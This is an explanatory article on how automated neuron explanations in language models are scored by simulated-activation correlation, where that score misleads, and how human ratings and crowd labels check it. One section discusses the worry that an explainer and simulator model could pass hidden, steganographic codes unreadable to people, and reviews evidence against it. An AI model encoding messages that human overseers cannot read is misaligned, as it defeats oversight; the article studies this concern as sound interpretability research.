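# Whether high-scoring explanations of neurons are right: human ratings and tests on model output

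## How a neuron explanation is written, simulated and scored

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. To make a prediction, the network computes many intermediate values, and a large share of them come from units called neurons. A neuron outputs one number, its activation, for every token of the text. The activation is close to zero on most tokens. When it is well above zero, researchers say the neuron fires.

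Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what the internal parts of a network do. In one of its older methods, a person reads the passages on which a neuron fires most strongly and writes down what they have in common. Nobody can do that for hundreds of thousands of neurons. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which they had GPT-4 write and score a short explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older OpenAI model. No person reads more than a small fraction of these explanations, so users of the data rely on the scores to decide which ones to trust. Whether a high score means that an explanation is right depends first on how the score is calculated.

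### From excerpts to a phrase

The procedure involves three models. The subject model, here GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), is the network whose neurons are being explained. The explainer writes an explanation of a neuron, and the simulator uses it to predict the neuron's activations on new text. GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator, in separate calls, and only the explanation passed from one to the other.

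GPT-2 XL is a stack of 48 blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token position separately. The neurons being explained are in the MLPs. Each block has 6,400 of them, for a total of 307,200.

The first step is to run a body of text through the subject model and record every neuron's activation on every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe this text as 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data. For each neuron, the program then gives the explainer the five excerpts that contain the neuron's highest single activations. Each token appears beside its activation, scaled from 0 to 10, where 10 is the neuron's maximum. The prompt also contains a few finished examples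 for other neurons and instructions to describe what this neuron responds to in a single sentence, without listing example words.

The explanation is usually a phrase, such as "days of the week", "color-related words" or "years, specifically four-digit years". Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) later examined these three real explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. The explainer receives only the neuron's strongest responses, so the five excerpts may not show other things that the neuron responds to more weakly.

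The format in which excerpts are shown to the explainer also affects the score, at least for weaker explainers. Lee and colleagues replaced the token-by-token listing with the plain text of the excerpt followed by a list of its strongly activating tokens. With GPT-3.5 as explainer, the average score on randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the difference between formats was not statistically significant.

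### From the phrase back to activations

In the second step, the simulator receives the explanation and an excerpt that the explainer did not see, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The program calculates each simulated activation by averaging the whole numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the simulator gives each one. An uncertain simulator therefore produces middling values. For example, if the simulator puts 50% on 0, 30% on 6 and 20% on 8, the simulated activation is 0 + 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4.

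OpenAI's public interface did not return the probabilities for GPT-4, so outside groups repeating the procedure had to use another model as the simulator. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Lee and colleagues used a variant of it. Because a score depends on the simulator as well as the explanation, scores from different papers are not strictly comparable, and a perfectly good explanation can score badly if the simulator makes poor use of it. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability*, their course notes on the OpenAI paper, that simulators improve with size but had still not matched people at the task in 2023.

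### The correlation

The third step compares the two sets of numbers. Write $a_i$ for the real activation on token $i$ and $s_i$ for the simulated one, with $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ for their averages over all tokens in the scoring set. The correlation score is the Pearson correlation between them:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

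The correlation score runs from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the real ones, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. OpenAI's code pools the tokens from all excerpts and computes a single correlation, rather than averaging over excerpts (Chen, 2026, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*).

To see how the formula behaves, suppose the explanation is "days of the week" and the text is "The shop opens on Tuesday morning". The neuron fires strongly on "Tuesday" and weakly on "on". The simulator gets "Tuesday" right, misses "on", and wrongly predicts some activity on "morning".

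| Token | Real | Simulated | Real minus mean | Simulated minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| shop | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| opens | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| on | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| morning | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The means are 1 and 2. The products of the paired deviations from these means add up to 28. The squared deviations add up to 20 for the real activations and 50 for the simulated ones, so the score is 28 / √(20 × 50), or about 0.89.

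Halving every simulated value and adding 3 changes the simulator's output to 3, 3, 3.5, 3, 7 and 4.5. These values are plainly wrong as a forecast, since they show the neuron active on every token in the sentence. But the deviations from the mean are half what they were, so the top of the fraction falls to 14, the sum of the simulated squares falls to 12.5, and the score, 14 / √(20 × 12.5), is again 0.89. Chen states the general rule that multiplying the predictions by any positive number and adding any constant leaves the score unchanged. For the same reason, the calibration step in OpenAI's procedure, which fits a straight line from simulated values to real ones, cannot change the score as long as the line slopes upwards. The score measures how closely the simulated activations rise and fall with the real ones, but not whether they are the right size, which matters a good deal to anyone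 who wants to put the simulated values back into the network.

The score in the table depends heavily on one token, "Tuesday", which contributes 24 of the 28 in the numerator. If the simulator had predicted 0 for "Tuesday" and kept its other predictions the same, the score would have dropped from 0.89 to −0.33. A simulator that predicted 8 for "Tuesday" and 0 for every other token would score 0.98, even though it would completely miss the neuron's response to "on". Deviations enter the formula as products and squares, so an activation far above the average affects the score much more than several modest ones, and an explanation that covers only a neuron's peaks can score close to 1.

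### Which excerpts count

The same explanation and simulator can score very differently on different text, and Bills and colleagues reported two versions of the score. The random-only version uses excerpts chosen at random. The top-and-random version uses five excerpts on which the neuron fires most strongly and five random ones, 640 tokens altogether. The program selects the top excerpts for scoring in the same way as those it shows the explainer, but the two sets don't overlap. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, took the twenty fragments on which the neuron fired most strongly, gave five to GPT-4 for the explanation and used another five for the score.

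The excerpts are mixed because neurons tend to fire rarely. If a neuron fires on one token in 10,000, the chance that it fires anywhere in five random excerpts is about 3%. In the other 97% of cases, the correlation is based on small fluctuations around zero, or is undefined because the activation never changes. A second reason, mentioned by Atkinson and Feucht, is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and no short phrase will cover them all. A score weighted toward the strongest activations at least shows whether the explanation captures the neuron's main theme.

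Top-and-random scores are considerably higher than random-only scores. Part of the gap comes from how correlation is calculated. If "Tuesday" is removed from the example above, as if the sampler had picked a sentence with no weekday, the correlation over the remaining five tokens is −0.34. The explanation and the simulator are unchanged, but the token both got right is missing. The rest of the gap reflects real failures, because random text contains the neuron's weak and middling activations in their natural proportion, and the explainer never saw those. Cunningham and colleagues found the same gap in their own data. They regard random excerpts as the true test if the sample is large enough, but expect small random samples to underestimate the correlation because so much of the activation is in a few rare tokens.

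The mixed set has its own weakness, which Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) measured in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They took units from vision and language models, each paired with the concept that described it best, and made each description far too broad by adding the concept label to random other inputs until twice as many had it. A sound measure should give the broadened description a lower score. With inputs drawn uniformly, the Pearson correlation fell for 99.9% of the units on average. With a set of 25 top-activating and 25 random inputs, it fell for only 60%. The top-activating inputs fit both the original and the broadened description, and the 25 random inputs often include none of the wrongly labelled ones. The failure therefore comes from the choice of inputs rather than the correlation formula. Larger random samples would avoid both problems, but every extra excerpt requires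 more simulator calls for each of 307,200 neurons.

### Scores across GPT-2 XL

OpenAI's announcement said that the "vast majority" of explanations scored poorly and that over 1,000 neurons, about one in three hundred, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues counted roughly 1,700 at that level. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports an average score of about 0.15 over all neurons, and Chen obtained 0.160 on a sample of 400. Scores decline from the early layers to the later ones, and the 1,000 best-scoring neurons are mostly in the early layers. Explanations also score lower for larger subject models.

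The square of a Pearson correlation is the share of the variance in the real activations that the simulated ones account for, after the best linear rescaling. That share is 64% at a correlation of 0.8 and about 2% at 0.15. OpenAI described explanations scoring 0.8 or above as ones that, according to GPT-4, "account for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". This description relies on GPT-4's judgement and covers only the neuron's strongest activations. OpenAI added that most of these well-explained neurons were "not very interesting".

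A low score can mean either that the explainer failed or that the neuron has no short description. Bills and colleagues explored the second possibility by searching for better units to explain than neurons. They started with a random direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. They had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the weights to bring the direction's activations closer to the simulated ones, and repeated the cycle. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions in layer 10 averaged 0.718 on top-and-random excerpts, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Because the search maximises the score directly, this result shows that high-scoring directions exist, but not how good their explanations are.

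Later work mostly finds its directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Each direction in the set is an SAE latent. A latent has an activation on every token, as a neuron does, so researchers explain and score it by the same procedure.

Scores for latents also vary widely. In one layer that Cunningham and colleagues examined, the first five latents had scores ranging from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57. *NeuronScope* (2026) still uses the Pearson correlation between simulated and real activations to judge explanations of neurons, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) applies it to SAE latents, with the same scale from 0 to 10.

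### Two meanings of "what a neuron does"

Saying that a neuron is "for" days of the week can mean that it fires on days of the week, which is a statement about its inputs. It can also mean that the model uses the neuron to handle days of the week, so that changing its activation would change what the model computes and writes. This second sense is the neuron's causal role. Huang and colleagues make the same distinction between a concept that a neuron encodes and one that the model uses.

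An explanation can accurately describe what activates a neuron without describing the neuron's effect on the rest of the model. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might be preparing a capital letter for the next word or adding one to a count of sentences. "Full stops" would accurately describe the inputs in both cases, and both neurons could get the same score. Cunningham and colleagues found an SAE latent that fires almost only on apostrophes. Removing it from the model's computation weakened the prediction of "s" as the next token more than any other prediction. One might guess this effect from the inputs alone, but establishing it required an intervention.

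The correlation score reflects only how a neuron responds to inputs, not how it affects the rest of the model. An MLP neuron has this effect through its output weights, which are applied after its activation is computed. Setting all of these weights to zero would remove the neuron's influence but leave its activations, explanation and score unchanged, so a neuron with no causal role can score 0.9.

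OpenAI acknowledged in its list of limitations that the method explains a neuron's behaviour as a function of the input text "without saying anything about its downstream effects". It also warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on text unlike the text used for scoring, "since they are simply describing a correlation".

The emphasis on peaks may widen the gap between inputs and effects. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that the highest range of activations in vision models accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs behind the lower activations are often very different. If language models are similar, a neuron has most of its influence through tokens other than those that dominate the correlation.

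Besides calculating correlations, Bills and colleagues asked people to judge the explanations. They also put simulated activations back into the subject model and measured how much its output changed. This second test takes a lot of compute, though, and the scores they published for the 307,200 neurons are correlations.

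## Whether people prefer the explanations that score higher

An explanation can get a high correlation score without any person understanding it, because models both write it and use it to predict the neuron's activations. But explanations are meant to tell people what a neuron responds to, so Bills and colleagues needed to know whether an explanation that works for the simulator also works for a human reader.

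### Why the score needed a human check

An explanation might work as a code. The explainer and the simulator are the same model, with the same associations between words, so a phrase that looks vague or irrelevant to a person could still lead the simulator to the right tokens. Atkinson and Feucht call this worry "steganography", the term for hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. The same worry appears in *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI"), lecture slides from National Taiwan University, as a question about whether the two models could share a secret language. The models would not have to intend this, because generating many explanations and keeping the highest-scoring ones tends to select phrases that the simulator happens to interpret in an odd but accurate way.

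Explanations that people can understand but would call wrong might also score high. In a 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, gave the example of a unit that fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation 'the word "stop"' is too broad, but a simulator that marks every "stop" can still reach a high correlation. OpenAI's researchers had already run into this problem. The contributions statement in their paper credits Leo Gao with finding a "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the explanations were overly broad.

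Users of Neuronpedia, a website where people write their own explanations and see them scored against GPT's, have also complained about flawed explanations getting high scores. One comment describes "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points". Another user concedes that the top-scoring explanation is accurate, but only "by overgeneralizing". These comments come from people whose own explanations had just scored lower, so they show that such cases occur, but not how common they are.

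Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that the simulator is itself an opaque model, so a high score could reflect a good description or just the simulator's skill at matching patterns. Human judgement is the obvious check, but researchers seldom use it. Of the eleven studies the survey lists as using simulator correlation, only three also appear in its list of human evaluations, and only Bills and colleagues and Lee and colleagues asked people whether the explanations were correct. Feldhus and Kopf attribute this to the cost and ambiguity of labelling a unit that responds to several things, and to a research community more interested in debugging tools for experts than in explanations for everyone else.

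### OpenAI's labelers

Bills and colleagues hired contractors to write and evaluate explanations. According to Feldhus and Kopf, the evaluators saw examples on which the neuron fired strongly and rated whether the explanation was a correct and plausible summary. They preferred explanations with higher scores.

People's preference for higher-scoring explanations is evidence against the worry that high scores come mainly from phrases only GPT-4 could use, since people would have no reason to prefer such phrases. But the preference is an average, so readers may still reject a minority of high-scoring explanations.

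How easily people can pick the better explanation also depends on how much the explanations differ. The Taiwanese slides show two neurons from OpenAI's data. GPT-4 explained one as "words and phrases related to performing actions correctly or properly", which scored 0.42, and the other as "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", which scored 0.14. A person who looked at the second neuron saw that it fires after a typing error earlier in the text. GPT-4's explanation missed this pattern and deserved its low score. Anyone who knew about the typing errors would reject it at once. Choosing between two reasonable explanations of the same neuron is harder, and researchers face that choice when they try to improve the method.

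### Ratings of five prompt formats

Lee and colleagues ran this harder kind of test on five formats for presenting excerpts to the explainer, each of which produced its own explanation of a neuron. Five of the authors served as raters because they thought the task needed too much expertise for crowdsourcing. Each rater looked at a neuron's activations in OpenAI's online viewer, rated the five explanations from 1 to 5, and picked the best. The interface did not show which format had produced which explanation. Each rater judged one neuron from each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, giving 240 evaluations per format.

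The table shows the raters' verdicts next to the average correlation scores when GPT-3.5 was the explainer. Both columns cover neurons whose original OpenAI explanations had scored above 0.35, but the raters saw far fewer of these neurons.

| What GPT-3.5 received | Average score | Average rating | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's token-by-token listing | 0.242 | 3.49 | 14% |
| Plain text, then a list of strongly activating tokens | 0.293 | 4.31 | 33% |
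| Plain text with those tokens in brackets | 0.260 | 4.05 | 18% |
| Brackets and list | 0.283 | 4.20 | 20% |
| Brackets and list, with activation values | 0.279 | 3.84 | 15% |

When the differences between formats were large, the human ratings and the simulator's scores put the formats in almost the same order. Only the third and fourth places are swapped, and OpenAI's format comes last on both measures. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the differences were small, and neither the scores nor the ratings separated the formats. The average ratings ran only from 4.27 to 4.40.

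This agreement is good support for using the score to compare methods, which is how most researchers use it. It is weaker evidence about individual explanations because it is between five averages. A format can have the best average on both measures even if, for many neurons, the explanation raters prefer is not the one that scores highest. The raters also designed four of the five formats. Concealing the source stopped them from knowingly favouring their own work, but they may have shared a preference for the kind of explanation their formats were built to produce.

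Lee and colleagues also tested the formats on OpenAI's 19 "neuron puzzles", which are artificial activation patterns made to fit a chosen explanation. They measured how close each format's answer came to the right one, using the similarity of the two sentences' embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning). With GPT-3.5, the format that raters put third came last on the puzzles, just behind OpenAI's. The differences were small and on the edge of statistical significance, so this is weak evidence that the ratings and puzzle scores conflict. But the puzzles allow answers to be checked against a known explanation, which is not possible when people rate explanations of real neurons.

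### Explanations written by people

The contractors also wrote explanations, and according to *用 AI 來解釋 AI*, theirs averaged 0.18 and GPT-4's averaged 0.15. Bills and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 "gives worse explanations than humans". The gap is small and both averages are low, but the result is evidence against the worry that GPT-4 passes itself hidden information in a code. If such a code were raising its scores much, GPT-4's explanations should have outscored those written by people, who don't know the code.

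By the following year, the ranking of human and automated descriptions had changed. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds for 100 random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The researchers' lab, Transluce, had produced descriptions for all 458,752 of the model's MLP neurons. For each neuron, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidates, and a simulator fine-tuned for the task selected the one with the highest correlation score.

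One of the authors wrote the human descriptions. This annotator was chosen from four experts for writing trial descriptions that consistently scored higher than the others'. The annotator saw the same pool of excerpts as the explainer, and could run drafts through the simulator and revise them to raise the score. On average, the annotator tried three descriptions and spent 3.6 minutes per neuron. Choi and colleagues then scored the best human and best automated description on excerpts not used to select them. The automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the automated description scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons.

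The fine-tuned simulator was trained on descriptions written by a similar automated explainer, which might have biased its scores towards that style. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct model, prompted in the way OpenAI had prompted GPT-4. The scores fell to 0.38 and 0.34, and the automated description scored higher on 65 neurons. Its advantage was smaller but still present, so it does not depend entirely on the fine-tuned simulator.

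The comparison shows that a cheap automated process can find descriptions from which a simulator predicts activations slightly better than it does from an expert's. It does not show that the automated descriptions are better than the expert's in other respects, because no person compared the two sets. Choi and colleagues used a simulator's scores to choose the annotator, guide the annotator's revisions, select the automated candidates and compare the final descriptions. The automated method also had 25 attempts per neuron against the annotator's three, and they found that the best score rises steadily with the number of attempts.

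In 2023, human-written explanations scored higher than automated ones, which was evidence against a code. That argument doesn't apply to Transluce's data, where the automated explanations score higher. Transluce's procedure also repeatedly selects explanations by score, which is the condition under which a code could develop. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning could teach the simulator "uninterpretable patterns" and lead it to give higher scores to descriptions that make less sense to people. They checked whether picking the best of 25 had overfitted the descriptions to the scoring excerpts, and found that scores on fresh excerpts differed by only 0.04 on average. But the same simulator scored both sets of excerpts, so a description that exploited one of its quirks would have done well on both. As a remedy, they suggest collecting the activations that people would predict from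 a description and training the simulator to match them.

### People doing the model's task

A more direct way to look for a code is to have people do the model's task and compare their answers with the model's. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a method for training SAEs, did this in a small study. It used GPT-5-mini to judge explanations of SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Three university recruits with high-school-level English then repeated the procedure on 30 latents, each making 450 predictions about activations. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, with about 12 disagreements per person.

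If the model had been relying on meanings that people cannot see, its predictions should have differed from theirs much more often. The match rate may somewhat overstate the agreement, because when most answers are obvious, two judges can agree on nearly all of them without agreeing on the difficult ones. The correlation between the scores from human predictions and those from model predictions was lower, at 0.74. Each person made only about 15 predictions per latent, so one or two disagreements can noticeably change a latent's score.

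In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) removed the explanation from the task. They showed the judge five short excerpts. Four activated the same SAE latent and had the activating tokens highlighted. The fifth was an intruder that did not activate the latent and had random tokens highlighted. The judge had to find the intruder, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 latents in SmolLM2, a very small language model, and were right 64% of the time. They were right more than 80% of the time on a third of the latents, and less than 30% of the time on about one in seven.

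Claude Sonnet 3.5 found much the same latents easy and hard as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between its accuracy and theirs. Two human judges correlated at 0.87 with each other on a smaller set of 40 latents. Where people and the model differed, people usually did better. Paulo and Belrose take this as a sign that language models are not picking up convoluted patterns that people would miss, since a model that did so should have been more accurate than people.

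They also compared the human results with scores that do depend on a written explanation. In fuzzing, a model receives the explanation and an excerpt with some tokens marked, and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. In detection, the model only predicts whether an excerpt activates the latent at all. EleutherAI describes fuzzing as the closer approximation to simulation. Human accuracy at finding intruders correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores and at 0.48 with detection scores. So people tend to be able to see a pattern for themselves in latents whose explanations score well on fuzzing.

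But this kind of agreement concerns the latent rather than the wording of its explanation. If a latent has an obvious pattern, any competent explanation will usually score high, even one that is slightly wrong. Choi and colleagues saw the same effect in neurons: human and automated descriptions tended to score high or low together. They describe this as agreement on how difficult each neuron is, and say it does not guarantee that the simulator shares people's preferences. Feldhus and Kopf list a 2024 study of SAEs by Rajamanoharan and colleagues that used both simulation and human raters, but the raters judged how far a latent responds to a single thing, which it can do even if its label is wrong.

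### Blind spots that raters and simulators share

In these studies, the labelers' judgments and the explanation scores are mostly based on the same kind of evidence, so agreement between them is less informative than it would be if the evidence were different. The labelers saw excerpts on which the neuron fired strongly, and the same kind of excerpt dominates the top-and-random score.

In the "stop" example, the broad explanation can score as well as the narrow one if no excerpt in the scoring set has "stop" in any other setting, as with the broadened descriptions that Oikarinen and colleagues tested. A human rater looking at these excerpts can't tell which explanation is right either, because that would take an excerpt with "bus stop" in it. The rater might prefer the narrow explanation because it fits the excerpts, or the broad one because it is simpler.

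People also recognize a unit's pattern more easily when they see only the excerpts that activate it most strongly. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, people found the intruder 78% of the time when the excerpts came from the highest tenth of a latent's activations, compared with 64% over the whole range. A rater who sees only the top excerpts is therefore likely to overestimate how consistent the latent is and how much the explanation covers.

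Even when people choose the best of several explanations, it may still be wrong. Choi and colleagues show five candidate descriptions for one Llama neuron whose excerpts include "ABLE", "NOTABUG" and the Italian word "stabilito". The candidate that mentions word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, and a reader comparing it with the excerpts would surely pick it too. The runner-up, about capital letters, "especially 'A', 'B'", scored 0.28. Without the winning candidate, the simulator would have ranked the capital letters description first. A rater might well have done the same, since the other three were about technical terms, official documentation and stability. The rater and the simulator would then have agreed on a description that cannot account for "stabilito", which is lowercase.

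Absolute ratings avoid this problem, but raters can be generous. In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-4's explanations received average ratings of about 4.3 out of 5. Explanations produced in the same way for neurons from the same pool had average correlation scores of around 0.22, which corresponds to about 5% of the variance in the activations. Part of the gap must be due to the simulator, a variant of GPT-3.5 that was probably worse than a person at predicting activations from an explanation. But a rater can also give a high mark to a phrase that fits the highlighted words without noticing how much it leaves out, because rating doesn't require predicting any activations.

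People are especially likely to accept an explanation that gets the theme right and the details wrong. A 2026 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes this failure in a different kind of model-written explanation, which describes in words a model's activations at a given token. These explanations typically matched the theme of the input text but sometimes made verifiably false claims about it. A reader could catch those errors by checking the text. To catch an error in a neuron explanation, a reader would need to see the cases it gets wrong, and top-activating excerpts are a poor place to find them.

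EleutherAI's blog post raises the opposite possibility, that people's standards are sound and the automated tests miss something. One author worked through 35 latents by hand, and the post warns that explanations people find good are not always aimed at high scores and may need different metrics. So when a rater and a simulator disagree, researchers need evidence that neither has used to find out which is wrong. Huang and colleagues got such evidence by checking whether neurons fire on all and only the inputs that fit their explanations. Researchers can also keep the human judges but change which inputs they see, since *Beyond Top Activations* points out that crowdsourced evaluations typically cover only the highest-activating ones.

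## Measuring correctness with human labels across all activation levels

People who see only top-activating inputs can rate a broad explanation as highly as an exact one. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen, Yan, Kulkarni and Weng tried to fix this by having people label inputs from a neuron's whole range of activation. They studied neurons in image models, not language models, but an image neuron also outputs a number for each input and is also explained by a short phrase, such as "ground beetle".

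### What the usual rating test measures

The evaluation of *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method that labels each neuron with a word from a fixed list, was typical. Three paid raters looked at the ten images that most activated a neuron and judged how well the description matched them. They did this for 200 random neurons in each of several layers, and on average they agreed with the descriptions. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) asked raters to answer "Does description accurately describe most of the above 10 images?" on a scale from 1 to 5.

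Suppose a neuron fires on beagles and on nothing else. The test set has 100 images: five beagles (two of them puppies), 15 other dogs, 30 other animals and 50 pictures with no animal. The raters see only the five beagles. Let $b_i$ be 1 if image $i$ is among the top-activating images and 0 if not, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the raters find the explanation's concept in it. The share of top images that fit the explanation is then

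$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i b_i c_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

Recall is the share of inputs activating the neuron that fit the explanation. Images outside the top set have $b_i = 0$ and drop out of the formula, so whether they fit the explanation doesn't affect recall. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the neuron. It has the same numerator but divides by $\sum_i c_i$, so someone has to check whether the other 95 images fit the explanation.

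| Explanation | Images that fit | Recall | Precision | Correlation over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a beagle | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| a beagle puppy | 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| a dog | 20 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| an animal | 50 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

On the rating test, "an animal" does as well as "a beagle" and much better than "a beagle puppy", even though nine out of ten animals don't activate the neuron. A rater using a five-point scale might give "an animal" a lower score for being vague, but the rater would be guessing, as in the "stop" example. When Oikarinen and colleagues broadened correct descriptions in the test described earlier, recall did not fall for any unit.

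### Putting a person in the simulator's place

In *Beyond Top Activations*, the raters never judge whether an explanation suits a neuron. They see a phrase and 15 images, and select the images that contain what the phrase names. The researchers then correlate these labels with the neuron's real activations. The person takes the simulator's place, and the score is still a Pearson correlation, with the label $c_i$ instead of the simulated activation:

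$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde a_i\,\tilde c_i, \qquad \tilde a_i = \frac{a_i-\bar a}{\sigma_a}, \quad \tilde c_i = \frac{c_i-\bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ are the standard deviations of the activations and the labels. The score is now lower if an image fits the explanation but does not activate the neuron, or activates the neuron but does not fit the explanation. The labels only record whether the concept is present, so even a correct explanation will score below 1 if the neuron fires more strongly on some beagles than on others.

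The images were the 50,000 in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each rating cost $0.004, so having three people label every image for one explanation of one neuron would have cost about $600. Evaluating a few thousand neurons this way could have cost about $1 million. The raters also made many mistakes, so the researchers needed ways to deal with both the cost and the mistakes.

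### Choosing which images to label

Most concepts are rare, so a random sample of images, which costs less to label than the full set, may contain no examples of the concept being tested. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a ground beetle, a random sample of 180 has about an 84% chance of containing none, which would leave the correlation undefined.

The researchers used importance sampling, which picks informative inputs more often and gives them less weight to compensate. The correlation is an average of the products $\tilde a_i \tilde c_i$, and the estimate varies least when each image's chance of selection is proportional to the size of its product. Nobody knows the labels in advance, so the researchers used rough estimates, $\hat c_i$, from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. The probability of drawing image $i$ was

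$$q(x_i) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x_i) + 0.2\cdot\frac{1}{N}, \qquad q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x_i) \propto |\tilde a_i\,\hat c_i|$$

where $\hat c_i$ is standardised in the same way as $\tilde c_i$. For a sample $S$ of $n$ images, the estimated correlation is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{1/N}{q(x_i)}\,\tilde a_i\,\tilde c_i$$

An image with ten times its chance in a uniform draw counts for a tenth as much. For a rare concept, the product is large for images that show the concept and activate the neuron. It can also be fairly large for images that clearly show the concept but don't activate the neuron, which the top-ten test never includes. The uniform part of the formula gives every image some chance of selection, so images that SigLIP scores incorrectly can still appear. It also keeps any image from counting more than five times its normal weight.

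According to *Beyond Top Activations*, this method needs about one thirteenth as many images as uniform sampling for the same accuracy. The benefit depends heavily on how well SigLIP detects the concept. In one simulation with 180 images per neuron, the average error fell from 68% with uniform sampling to 9% with this method for concepts that SigLIP detects almost perfectly. For concepts it detects little better than chance, the error was about 27% with either method.

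### Correcting raters' mistakes

The researchers estimated that a rater on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, mislabels about 23% of images. At this error rate, the images a rater wrongly marks as showing a rare concept far outnumber the ones marked correctly. A single rater looking for ground beetles in all 50,000 images would correctly mark about 38 of the 50 that show one and wrongly mark about 11,500 others.

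Several people can rate each image, but a majority vote ignores how rare the concept is. The researchers used Bayes' rule instead, which combines the votes with a prior, the probability that the concept is present before anyone has voted. If $k$ of $m$ raters say yes, each rater errs with probability $\eta$, and the prior is $\beta$, the label becomes

$$c_i = \frac{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k} + (1-\beta)\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

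The researchers ran this calculation with two priors. One was a fixed 5% for every image, which leaves the labelling to people. The other was SigLIP's own estimate for the image, which makes the label a mixture of human and machine judgement. With three raters and $\eta = 0.23$, the formula gives these labels:

| Yes votes out of three | Majority vote | Fixed 5% prior | SigLIP prior of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
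| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

With the fixed prior, two yes votes out of three are weak evidence that a rare concept is present, because two raters making a mistake is more likely than the concept being there. When the prior comes from SigLIP, a value close to 0 or 1 can outweigh the votes of two of the three raters. Using SigLIP makes the estimates more accurate on average, but they are then no longer an independent human check on an automated score, particularly one that also comes from SigLIP.

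The formula treats all images as equally hard, which is unrealistic. The researchers tried letting the error rate vary from image to image, but that version did slightly worse. They suspect that even nine ratings are too few to tell how hard an image is.

### Cost, accuracy and agreement

In the main study, three raters labelled each of 180 images for every neuron-explanation pair. At $0.004 per rating, the 540 ratings cost $2.16 per pair. The study tested five explanation methods on 100 random neurons from each of two models, for a total of 1,000 pairs and $2,160. The researchers estimate that uniform sampling with majority voting would have cost about $90,000 for the same accuracy.

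They estimated the accuracy in a trial on ten neurons with clear-cut concepts. Nine raters labelled each of 600 images per neuron, and ImageNet's labels served as the correct answers. With three raters and 180 images, the estimated correlation would typically be off by about 25% of its true value with the fixed prior and about 20% with the SigLIP prior, or about 0.05 and 0.04 if the true correlation were 0.20. This is accurate enough to compare methods over 100 neurons, but not accurate enough to distinguish between two similar explanations of one neuron.

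These estimates were better in an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. There, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) put the raters' error rate at 13% after a trial on five neurons. They used two raters and 90 images, paid $0.72 per pair, and expected errors of 16% and 12%. Raters made more errors in the later, larger trial, so the same kind of study now costs three times as much and is expected to be less accurate.

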